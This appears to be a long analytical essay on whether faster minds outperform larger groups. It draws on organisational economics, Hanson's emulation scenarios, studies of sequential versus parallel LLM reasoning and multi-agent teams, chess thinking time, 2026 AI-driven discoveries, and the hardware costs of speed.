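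In Radner's fastest arrangement, every manager starts by combining an equal share of the reports. Half the managers then pass their results to the other half, and the halving repeats until one manager has the total. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives the time for N reports and P managers as N/P + log₂ P. The table applies this formula to 1,024 reports, counting each report or message read as one step.

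| Managers | Steps until the total is ready | Items read by everyone together | Speed at which one mind would match them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 16 | 68 | 1,039 | 15 times |
| 128 | 15 | 1,151 | 68 times |
| 512 | 11 | 1,535 | 93 times |

Sixteen managers do almost as well as one mind at 16 times the speed, so a firm would gain little by buying speed for this job. Beyond that, the gains from adding managers shrink quickly, and going from 128 to 512 saves only four steps. The model also covers only operations that people can do in any grouping, such as adding up numbers or finding the largest. Writing a strategy based on 1,000 reports doesn't fit the model, because the importance of one report may depend on what is in the others.

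The arrangement also affects accuracy. Schulte and Grüner consider managers who compare their current favourite with the next candidate and sometimes discard the better one. If each comparison has a 1% chance of error, then by their formula a lone manager has less than a 10% chance of choosing the best of 1,024 candidates, because the best one may have to win hundreds of comparisons. A tree of 512 managers has a 90% chance, because the best candidate has to win only ten. A single fast mind could get the same benefit by keeping notes and running the comparisons as a knockout tournament.

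Delay matters most when conditions are changing. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, showed that delay can limit the size of firms. If several small firms merge, each division can still forecast its own sales, but headquarters has to combine the forecasts before setting total output, and by then its information is older than a small firm's would be. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, held the firm's decision fixed and asked how many managers should work on it. The best number is small both when conditions change very fast, because a large staff's conclusions arrive too late, and when conditions hardly change, because a few managers can keep up.

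Faster managers should therefore make larger firms workable. In Van Zandt's model (*Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, 2002), speeding up managers makes the best hierarchy larger and leaves fewer decisions to its lower levels. The effect depends on how much the world changes while the managers think. If they think twice as fast but their markets also change twice as fast, perhaps because rivals have sped up too, their information is just as out of date as before, so the firm saves on management costs but has no reason to centralise.

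In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992) argue that the cost of coordinating workers can limit the division of labour, as well as the size of the market, which Adam Smith had identified as a limit. They point out that a large city has many doctors with the same specialty, who could divide it further if a shortage of patients were the only obstacle. In their model, a larger team lets each member concentrate on fewer tasks but costs more to coordinate. The best team size is where the gain from one more member equals the added coordination cost. This size grows as there is more to know and shrinks when coordination gets harder.

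A fast mind could do several specialists' jobs without coordinating with anyone, and it would have time to learn them. At 20 times normal speed, it could work through six years of textbooks and lectures in under four months. Over a calendar year, it could practise each of 20 jobs for as many hours as an ordinary specialist practises one. But it would also age 20 years in that time, and nobody knows how well one memory would hold 20 professions.

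### Interruptions and handovers

A fast mind can get further in one stretch of attention, but how much it gains from this depends on how long the stretches last. Gloria Mark, Victor González and Justin Harris followed 24 office workers for *No Task Left Behind?* (2005) and found that they spent about 11 minutes on one piece of work before switching to another. If a mind running at 20 times normal speed were interrupted every 11 minutes by the clock, it would have more than three and a half hours of its own time between interruptions. But the workers interrupted themselves nearly as often as other people interrupted them, and a fast mind might also interrupt itself, shortening these stretches.

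The same study found that people took about 25 minutes on average to return to interrupted work, and they spent much of that time on other jobs. The figure is now popularly cited as the time people need to recover from an interruption. Recovery does take some time. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, examined 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers. The programmers started editing code within a minute of coming back in only a tenth of the sessions. Usually they looked through other parts of the program first.

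In laboratory experiments, people easily lose their place in a sequence. In *Momentary interruptions can derail the train of thought* (2014), Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and Zach Hambrick had 300 people repeat a series of steps in a fixed order. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which people went to the wrong step, and those of about four and a half seconds tripled it. Interruptions do less harm when a task requires little memory. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark and two other colleagues interrupted people who were answering emails. The interrupted people finished slightly sooner and wrote equally good replies, though they reported more stress.

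Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on handovers, because doctors pass patients to colleagues at the end of every shift. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a standard handover routine in nine children's hospitals, and medical errors fell by 23%. Part of the usual harm from handovers therefore comes from doing them badly. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial in 117 American surgical training programmes, half of which let trainees work longer shifts to stay with their patients. Those trainees handed over less often in the middle of a case, but about 9% of patients in both groups died or had serious complications. Tiredness may have cancelled out the benefit of continuity.

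Editing a colleague's code is roughly like taking over half-finished work. Gote and colleagues found much lower output per person in software teams whose members did more of it. This is only indirect evidence, because difficult code may both take longer to change and need attention from more people. Doctors and programmers can write down most of what their successors need, but this is harder for someone halfway through a proof.

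### Polymath

In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested on his blog that a large group could solve a hard problem by posting every small idea as it came to them. Ideally, he wrote, no single person would have to think very hard. The first Polymath project looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses in many dimensions. If the board has enough dimensions, anyone who fills a small fixed fraction of its squares must complete a line. A proof had existed since 1991, but it used advanced methods from another field. Within 37 days, 27 people had posted about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had very probably found an elementary proof.

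Posting early let people correct each other's mistakes within hours and supply facts that others didn't know. But Gowers had expected dozens of regular contributors and got a handful, all of whom he already knew. Joining late was hard because the comments ran to about 170,000 words, which would take more than 11 hours to read at the speed of a novel, and mathematics takes much longer. As with the training in Brooks's example, every newcomer has to spend this time.

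A later project shows more clearly that the group was good at improving existing methods. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, after years of working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 70 million apart. Terence Tao then organised a Polymath project that cut this bound to 4,680 within months. The work divided well because Zhang's bound depended on several estimates that people could improve separately. That November, James Maynard cut the bound to 600 with a different method, which he had worked out alone and Tao had also found independently. The group adopted this method and reached 246 in 2014.

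Another project, on the Erdős discrepancy problem, began in 2010 and stalled. Tao solved the problem in 2015, using the group's simplification, a recent theorem by two other mathematicians, and a suggestion from a reader of his blog. In both cases the group did useful work on parts of the problem, but the decisive step came from someone thinking alone. Two famous problems are a small sample, and Tao was central to both, but they suggest that a faster Zhang or Maynard would have saved more time than a larger group.

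### Why some emulations would run fast

The economist Robin Hanson has thought in most detail about which jobs would go to fast minds. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by emulations and assumes that, over a very wide range of speeds, an emulation that is twice as fast costs about twice as much to run. The same amount of thinking then costs about the same at any speed in that range, so the best speed for each emulation depends on other considerations.

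Some of these concern keeping pace with machines and with other emulations. An emulation that controls a machine has to react about as fast as the machine moves. Small bodies swing and turn more quickly than large ones, so a body suited to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would be about a millimetre tall. Emulations who often talk to each other would want similar speeds, and Hanson expects them to settle on a few standard ones, each about eight times as fast as the next. Two emulations would notice a delay in conversation if they were more than 15 kilometres apart at 1,000 times human speed, or more than 15 metres apart at a million times.

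A firm may also want fast minds for a project when a rival is working on the same thing, or when the economy would otherwise change a great deal before the project finished. A faster negotiator can think more between replies and may win the argument. This advantage gives a firm a reason to pay for speed but doesn't raise total output, and if both sides speed up, they may both pay more for the same result.

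The last two reasons are closest to Brooks's concerns. When two tasks need close coordination, one emulation running at double speed can do both, so two emulations don't have to meet to discuss them. However, it has to switch between the tasks and may be less suited to one of them. Emulations could also rest at high speed. One that works for 12 hours and then rests for 12 hours at 12 times its working speed would be away for only an hour.

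### The fast manager and the lone developer

Hanson illustrates coordination within one mind with a firm of 256 workers in teams of four. The teams' 64 line managers report to 16 managers, who report to four more, who report to one at the top. Hanson replaces these 21 upper managers with a single emulation running at 21 times the speed of everyone else. Every line manager then reports directly to the emulation, and the firm has three levels instead of five.

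The fast manager has 21 hours of thinking time per clock hour, or nearly 20 minutes for each line manager. Each of the original 16 managers had four line managers and could give each of them only 15 minutes. The larger gain is in settling disputes. In the ordinary firm, a clash between teams in different divisions may have to go up three levels and back down, losing detail at every step. In Hanson's firm, the fast manager already knows both sides. The line managers would have to speed up temporarily for meetings, or the fast manager would spend most of each conversation waiting. In one version of a model by the economist Andrea Patacconi, greater urgency also favours flatter hierarchies in which each manager has more subordinates.

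Removing levels has a drawback, because a second manager may catch a mistake that the first one missed. The fast manager also ages 21 years every calendar year, so a 40-year career lasts less than two calendar years. The firm then faces the kind of handover it was trying to avoid, unless it has kept a younger copy of the manager.

Hanson expects some programmers to go further and spend a whole subjective lifetime building one software system, alone or in a very small team. If both of Brooks's factors of seven applied to one person, OS/360 would have taken that person about 100 years, or 37 days at 1,000 times human speed. The factor for communication is plausible. At the rate Gote and colleagues found, cutting a team from a thousand people to ten would raise output per person between five and eleven times, though this extrapolates a long way from open-source projects. But a century is longer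 than an ordinary career. Hanson thinks that minds become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, and whoever took over the system would have to work with a hundred years of decisions that someone else had made alone.

Critics of the fast-manager idea have asked why the firm wouldn't speed up everyone. At 16 times the original speed, sixteen workers, four line managers and one boss would do as much work per day as 256 workers and 64 line managers.

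| Firm | Minds | Hours of workers' time per clock hour | Hours of upper managers' time per clock hour | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 341 | 256 | 21 | 5 |
| One manager at 21 times the speed | 321 | 256 | 21 | 3 |
| Everyone at 16 times the speed | 21 | 256 | 16 | 3 |

The small team has 210 possible pairs of people instead of more than 51,000, and the firm needs enough computer memory for 21 minds instead of 321. If a thought costs the same at any speed, the small team looks better by almost every measure.

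Hanson replied that fast minds have to be close together to talk without delay, so they would need expensive space in a city center and wouldn't want to run faster than their work with others required. He added that most tasks need to be done by a particular time, with little reward for finishing much earlier.

The point about distance depends on the starting speed. At 16 times human speed, colleagues could be more than 900 kilometres apart before they noticed a delay. But Hanson's typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed. Speeding it up 16 times, to 16,000 times human speed, would reduce the limit to about 900 metres, and many customers and suppliers would be farther away than that. The point about deadlines is weaker, because the small team finishes its work on the same day as the large one. It applies only to speeding up all 341 minds, which is unnecessary.

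Specialisation is a better argument for the larger firm. Hanson's book notes that slow emulations can each take on fewer tasks and do them better. If the 256 workers are translators who each know a different language, each member of a team of 16 would have to learn 16 languages. If the 256 workers are instead all writing parts of the same program, the firm has little reason to employ that many.

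## What longer reasoning achieves that more attempts do not

Researchers can give the same language model either a longer chain of steps or more separate attempts at a question, and compare the scores. This is close to speeding up a person's thinking tenfold to see how their work changes, which nobody can do. These tests measure the value of depth, but they don't hold time fixed. A chain ten times as long takes about ten times as long to write, so only a faster model could finish it by the original deadline.

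### Two ways to spend the same tokens

Suppose a model has 24,000 tokens to answer a mathematics question. It could write a single chain of reasoning, in which it might notice at token 9,000 that it had made a mistake and redo the calculation. Or it could write six 4,000-token attempts in parallel, and a program could pick the most common answer. Voting works well when the wrong attempts give different answers. But if 30% of attempts are right and 40% give the same wrong answer, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

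*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared parallel and sequential attempts on five open models. The models answered graduate-level science questions and two years of questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. They made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. Parallel attempts were made separately, while each sequential attempt built on the ones before it.

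The sequential version won 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Its median advantage was about 17 percentage points in mathematics but only 2.5 in science. In the most lopsided case, the large model Qwen3-235B correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions from 2025 with six sequential attempts, but only 9 with six parallel attempts.

Much of that gap probably comes from the limit on each attempt. A hard competition problem can take more than 4,096 tokens, so a separate attempt may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, while a sequential one can continue from the last. Alibaba, which developed the model, reported a score of about 70% on the same exam when the model had enough tokens to finish, close to the 77% it reached sequentially here. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attempts too short for the problem do badly even in large numbers, but weaker evidence that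 a model gains from thinking further once it has finished.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested that second case in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* and got the opposite result. They let each attempt finish naturally, then had the model either answer again with its earlier solutions in view or start afresh. Starting afresh worked better on the 2025 AIME and on 167 programming problems.

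The gap most likely arose because models shown their earlier answers tended to repeat them. On a counting problem whose answer is 735, one model gave 147 as its seventh solution and again as its eighth, with almost the same working. Taking a vote among the sequential answers didn't close the gap. The length of the text didn't explain it either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy at 62% to 63%. Models also wrote much less new reasoning in later rounds, so the sequential attempts used less compute than the attempts they were compared with.

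The two results are compatible. A model needs a chain of reasoning long enough to reach an answer, and short attempts are a poor substitute. Once it has an answer, starting over tends to be more useful than reviewing the same work.

### Problems that short chains cannot solve

In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues designed problems to make chain length matter as much as possible. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points. The links form two separate paths, and the model must decide which of two endpoints is on the same path as the starting point. The natural method is to follow the links one at a time.

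For their theory, the researchers assumed that each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one point. If each path has 100 links, an attempt with 49 look-ups or fewer is right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing, so taking a vote among such attempts doesn't help.

A second kind of problem has a row of junctions, each joined to the next by a short route and a long one. A chain of reasoning with slightly more steps than it needs to take the long route every time almost always succeeds. A chain with less than three quarters as many steps succeeds only if it is luckier than average in its choice of routes, which becomes exponentially less likely as the row gets longer. The number of short attempts needed for a reliable vote therefore grows exponentially. Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models trained on the task and in a 32-billion-parameter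 reasoning model from DeepSeek. Over part of the range, offsetting a small cut in chain length required a large increase in attempts.

These problems prove that the advantage of depth can be enormous, but researchers chose them for that purpose. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) has models carry out a long series of simple operations, which is closer to routine work. At each turn, Google's Gemma 3 model either reasoned step by step or took a vote among several immediate answers, using about the same number of tokens either way. Voting helped slightly, but step-by-step reasoning helped far more.

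### When more thinking stops helping

Making a chain of reasoning longer eventually stops helping. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained nothing from extending a single chain beyond about 32,000 tokens, while a version trained to reason along several paths and combine them kept improving. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that making a model continue reasoning past its normal stopping point can lower its accuracy. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel chains were around 22% more accurate than one chain extended this way.

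Parallel methods also waste some of the extra time. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) tracks the vote while the chains are still running and finds that the majority answer usually stops changing long before the longest chain ends. Accuracy in those tests did not rise steadily with either the number of chains or their length.

The point at which a longer chain of reasoning stops helping depends on the model as well as the problem. A person who gets stuck after an hour on a proof hasn't shown that the proof needs only an hour of reasoning. The models in these tests were mostly small, and recent systems have worked usefully for days. The limit still matters to someone deciding whether to buy a faster mind, because speed adds little once the mind is repeating itself.

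### What a reliable checker changes

Parallel attempts are much more valuable when a checker can recognise a right answer, because only one attempt then has to succeed. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including a success, but a vote among them would almost certainly not select the right answer.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help a model fix real software faults. An open model fixed 15.9% of the faults when given one attempt at each, and 56% when given 250 attempts and credited if any of them worked. Automatic tests could pick out the successful attempts. On mathematics problems without such a checker, choosing the answer by vote stopped improving results within the first few hundred attempts.

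*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) provides an even clearer case. It describes a small puzzle-solving model with a component that estimates whether a solution is correct. A hundred parallel runs took 0.18 seconds per puzzle. One long run with the same total computation took 8 seconds and was about 11 percentage points less accurate. Many of the parallel runs reached a valid solution within a few steps, and the model could stop as soon as it detected one.

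Checking the final answer can't make up for attempts that are too short. In a maze with 20 two-way forks, an attempt that has time for only one route and guesses at each fork gets through about once in a million tries, even with a perfect checker at the exit. An attempt with enough time to back out of dead ends needs at most 20 detours. Gu and colleagues also found that a perfect checker could widen the lead of separate attempts over repeated ones, but their separate attempts were already long enough to solve the problem.

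Many real tasks fall between the puzzle and the maze. *WybeCoder* (2026) has models write programs along with machine-checkable proofs that the programs are correct. The best balance between rounds of correction and fresh attempts depended on the total budget, and possibly on how the developer had trained the model.

### How errors build up along a chain

A longer chain of reasoning has more chances to go wrong. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, then a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

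| Reliability of each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Running the same mind faster doesn't change the figures in this table, because the mind makes the same mistakes sooner. But the time saved can be used for checking. Suppose a mind that gets 99.9% of steps right checks every step and corrects nine out of ten errors. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If checking doubles the work, a mind running at ten times normal speed still finishes in a fifth of the original time.

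Parallel attempts can also make a chain of steps more reliable if the system votes after each step, not just at the end. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. The system sampled each move repeatedly until one option was several votes ahead, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake. If a step has two options and each attempt is right 99% of the time, waiting for a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a million, so a chain of 1,000 such steps succeeds 99.9% of the time.

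That chain was still a million moves long, and the copies only made errors less likely. The puzzle also has a simple rule for finding the next move, which the researchers gave to the model. Research has no such rule, and copies of one model may share a misunderstanding, in which case they would vote for the same wrong answer.

Errors in real chains aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that models make more mistakes once the record of their work contains earlier ones, although models that reason before each answer largely avoid this. Because of this compounding, the table may be too optimistic. It is too pessimistic for exploratory work, because someone looking for a proof can follow many false leads and lose only time, provided they can recognise them as false.

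### One agent or a team

An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, taking an action such as a web search, reading the result and choosing the next action. Several agents can divide a task much as people do and, like people, they have to explain their work to each other.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. In the "independent" kind, the agents worked apart and a program joined their results. In the other three, they talked to each other, reported to a coordinator or did both. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so each team member had a smaller share. The table gives average success rates; those marked "about" follow from the percentage changes in the paper.

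| Type of task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. One could read the news about a merger, another could read the companies' filings, and a third could assess the likely effects on operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent made one kind of wall in three actions: looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among different agents, and used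 its budget on messages even though the job needed almost no communication.

On average across all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did about as well as a single agent. They generally did worse where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though some did slightly better on the office tasks. The Minecraft result shows that dividing a short sequence of steps can hurt performance, but it is little evidence of how a team would handle a sequence of thousands of steps.

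Independent agents also produced 17.2 times as much wasted work after errors as a single agent, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. But the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the increase in wasted work didn't help predict performance once the analysis included other features of the team.

Later work has controlled token use more strictly. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens. The questions required linking several facts, such as who directed a particular film, where that director was born, and something about that place. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, one agent averaged 29% accuracy and a two-agent debate 37%. With 500, one agent averaged 39% and the debate 38%. At every larger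 budget, too, a single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. A message is made from what its sender knows, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the sender had. A single agent that sees all the material therefore has no theoretical reason to do worse than one that reads summaries of it. The argument assumes the single agent makes good use of what it sees. When the material is long or full of distractions, a team that filters it may do better.

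A team of agents makes more attempts than one agent, so a fairer test of teamwork compares the team with separate attempts by the same model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed nine studies in this way. In one, a single attempt scored 67.0% on average, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a vote among their initial answers before the debate scored 74.7%. Across the studies, teams averaged about four points below baselines that used repeated attempts or a matched budget. In a further experiment, each agent had only part of the evidence, which should favour discussion, yet the debate scored below random guessing.

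These comparisons treat all tokens as equal and leave out elapsed time, which may be the buyer's main concern. In *RoboTeam* (2026), where agents controlled groups of robot arms in real time, teams of agents were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as a single agent on the median task. With the largest groups of arms, the median task took one agent 22 hours and a hierarchical team 5.5 hours. The arms could work at the same time, so more of the work could be done in parallel than is usually possible with a proof. The teams also used more tokens than the single agent to save that time.

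Teams can also lose time on work that looks divisible. According to *SquidAgent* (2026), plans written by language models include the obvious dependencies between subtasks but miss hidden ones, such as a shared naming convention or a design choice that affects several parts. A single agent settles these as it works, but parallel agents may make incompatible choices, and fixing them can take longer than doing the whole job in order.

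### Thinking time in chess

Chess programs provide decades of evidence on the value of longer thinking, and the result of each game is easy to score. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller had the program Komodo play thousands of games against itself, giving one side twice as much time as the other. Doubling the time from 10 to 20 seconds per game, plus a little per move, added about 144 rating points, enough to score 70% in a match. The gain fell with each further doubling. Doubling from 21 to 43 minutes added about 51 points, enough to score 57%.

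The eight doublings he tested added about 770 points in total, a very large difference in strength. Draws cause part of the decline. They become more common as both sides play better, which leaves fewer games for the stronger side to win.

Spreading a chess program's search over many processors helps less than making a single processor faster by the same factor. The program skips many moves because it has already found something better, but a processor that starts early on another branch doesn't yet have that information. It spends time on positions that a single fast processor would have skipped.

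Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu (2002) estimated this loss for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its 480 chess chips ran at about 12% efficiency in quiet positions and 8% in tactical ones, so together they were equivalent to about 58 and 38 fully efficient chips. A single chip 480 times as fast would have given Deep Blue the equivalent of between three and four more doublings of thinking time. At 50 to 100 rating points per doubling, the loss would be roughly 150 to 360 points. The parallel machine was still the right choice, because nobody could build a chip 480 times as fast.

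More thinking time helps people too. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in games at the usual slower pace. Chess probably benefits more from extra thinking than most work does, because the rules are fixed and the player never has to wait for an experiment.

### How long the discoveries of 2026 took

Several AI discoveries of 2026 came with an account of how the agents worked.

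| Result | Elapsed time | Agents | Depth or width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme system found in DNA databases | 21 hours | about 950 | mostly width |
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | about 60 hours | several, number not disclosed | both |
| Attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher | about a week | not disclosed | both |
| Breakdown of the Euler equations | about 50 hours | nearly 100 | both, shares unknown |
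| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | 88 hours, plus 17 for a computer-checked version | about 10,000 | both |

The widest example is the DNA search described in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), in which agents explored large collections of DNA for unfamiliar families of proteins. The work divides easily because agents can examine each stretch of DNA separately. The 950 agents put in about 20,000 agent-hours in less than a day. A single agent would have had to run up to 950 times as fast to do the same search in the same time. One agent made the decisive observation when it spotted the repeated sequences by eye, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). How much the agents found unaided is in dispute, because a former Copenhagen doctoral researcher told CNN that his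 old team had shared essentially the same unpublished finding with Claude.

The attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, relied more on a connected line of thought. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the agents reviewed the literature, found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics, turned it into an attack and tested that attack. Each stage depended on the one before. Having more than one agent helped at the crucial point, when one had dismissed the key idea as infeasible and another worked out how to use it. A single agent running twice as fast might have dismissed the idea and moved on. A researcher also occasionally guided the agents, mostly on managing the project.

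In the AES work, later agents read the findings and criticisms that earlier ones had left, so a single chain of reasoning ran through many agents. The agents wrote about a billion tokens in total. At 50 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a large model, one agent would have needed more than seven months to write that much. The run lasted about a week, so at that speed an average of about 33 agents must have been writing at once.

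OpenAI has given the fullest account of a major proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working together proved that it can, when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine also reported the number of agents and that a computer had formally checked the proof.

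The run was highly parallel, with groups of agents trying different ways to prove or disprove the conjecture, but it also had stages that had to happen in order. About 100 agents first solved a similar problem for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI's researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model before the proof was finished.

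The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for this proof, or roughly 13 million each, and exchanged 2.7 million messages. One agent at the same speed would have taken about a century to write as much, though it would presumably have skipped the work that groups duplicated. The run lasted 88 hours, so the proof's serial depth, meaning its longest chain of dependent steps, was at most 88 hours at that model's speed by the route the agents took. If the agents had thought ten times as fast, and their tools and the researchers directing them had kept up, the same run would have taken about nine hours.

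## What it costs to run a mind faster

Running ten times as many agents takes ten times as many chips. Making each agent ten times as fast might cost the same, cost far more, or be impossible on the available hardware. The outcome depends on how much of the calculation behind a single thinking step can happen in parallel, so the distinction between work and depth also applies within each step. Engineers can measure the cost of speed for language models, but for emulations it is still a matter of theory.

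### Why an emulation might be cheap to speed up

Neurons are slow, and the brain can do as much as it does only because 86 billion of them work at once. A processor that performs billions of operations a second can simulate many neurons in turn. An engineer can therefore double a brain emulation's speed by giving each processor half as many neurons. The emulation then needs twice as many processors for half as long, so each thought costs the same. Hanson expects this to hold from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

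Above that range, he expects each extra 1% of speed to add more than 1% to the cost, and this premium to grow without limit as speed approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Signal speeds show why there has to be a maximum. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second and cross a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. At a million times human speed, the same signal would have to cross in 1.5 nanoseconds. Light travels 45 centimetres in that time, so a machine the size of a brain could just about keep up. At a billion times human speed, light travels less than half a millimetre in the 1.5 picoseconds available, so the machine would have to be about that small.

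The speed of light also accounts for the 15-kilometre limit on conversation at 1,000 times human speed. People take roughly a tenth of a second to react, and in that time light can travel 15,000 kilometres and back. An emulation running 1,000 times faster reacts in a tenth of a millisecond, in which light can travel only 15 kilometres and back. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit there is closer to 10 kilometres.

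Halving an emulation's speed halves the processing it needs, but it still has to store the same memories. If memory costs m per hour, and processing costs c per hour at human speed, then an emulation at s times human speed costs m + cs per clock hour, or c + m/s per hour of its own time. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson used this to estimate the slowest speed worth buying. Slowing down saves a lot of money only until memory costs as much as processing. Beyond that point, even stopping the emulation completely would save no more than half the bill.

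Hanson's middle estimate for this slowest speed was a ten-billionth of human speed, within a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. At that middle speed, an emulation that had been running since the Big Bang would have experienced about 1.4 years.

### The limits from communication and energy

Hanson's cost curve assumes that the parts of a simulated brain can exchange signals quickly enough. Adding processors divides up the calculation, but each processor must still receive signals from neurons on the others. Suppose that simulating a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity takes 90 microseconds of calculation and 10 of communication, and that the communication time stays fixed. Ten times as many processors would cut the total from 100 microseconds to 19, so the emulation would run 5.3 times as fast and each thought would cost nearly twice as much. A hundred times as many processors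 would make it 9.2 times as fast at eleven times the cost per thought. By Amdahl's law, no number of processors could make it ten times as fast, because the communication time would remain.

Communication between processors is a less severe problem because most of the brain's connections are short. A processor simulating a small cube of tissue mainly needs signals from neighbouring cubes. Signals between distant regions take several milliseconds in a real brain, which also gives the machine time to deliver them. But dividing the brain among more processors makes each cube smaller, with more surface for its volume, so communication still becomes a larger share of the work.

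Delays in today's networks set a much lower limit than Hanson's figure of a million times human speed. Detailed simulations usually advance in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond. If the machines exchange messages after every step, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the emulation can't run faster than ten times human speed. If the delays in real nerve fibres mean the machines only need to exchange messages once per simulated millisecond, the limit rises to 100 times.

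Running a mind much faster would probably take special hardware, with separate circuits for individual neurons. The BrainScaleS project at Heidelberg University has built small examples, chips that each run 512 artificial neurons about 1,000 times as fast as biological ones. These chips support Hanson's view that electronics could far outpace neurons, but they don't show that cost would stay proportional to speed in a machine with 86 billion artificial neurons.

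Another objection is that raising a chip's clock rate, instead of adding chips, usually increases the energy per operation, because faster switching needs a higher voltage. That energy grows with roughly the square of the voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, doubling the rate takes four times the energy per operation and eight times the power, all of which turns into heat.

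Chips running below their top speed can be sped up without using much more energy per token. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) describes a machine that is twice as fast as its predecessor, largely because it runs the same chip at higher power and a higher clock rate. The paper says power also doubles, which would leave the energy per token about the same. ServeTheHome gives a better figure, ten times as many tokens per watt. The energy objection is therefore strongest near the top speed of a given kind of chip. It matters less for Hanson's proportional range, which depends on adding processors.

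### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody can test Hanson's curve, because nobody has emulated a human brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes basic models that include every neuron of a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly. Models of the mouse brain cover only individual regions, and one of them includes 50,000 neurons from the visual cortex. A 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain reproduced the fly's responses in feeding and grooming, but with most of the simulated brain switched off.

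Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the graphics chips that also run most AI systems. They had to guess the wiring from a coarse brain scan. The simulation ran at 1/120th of human speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, a simulated hour would cost about $3.4 million. Schons says the greater obstacle is a lack of data for setting the models' parameters. The best recordings so far capture about half of the worm's roughly 300 neurons at once.

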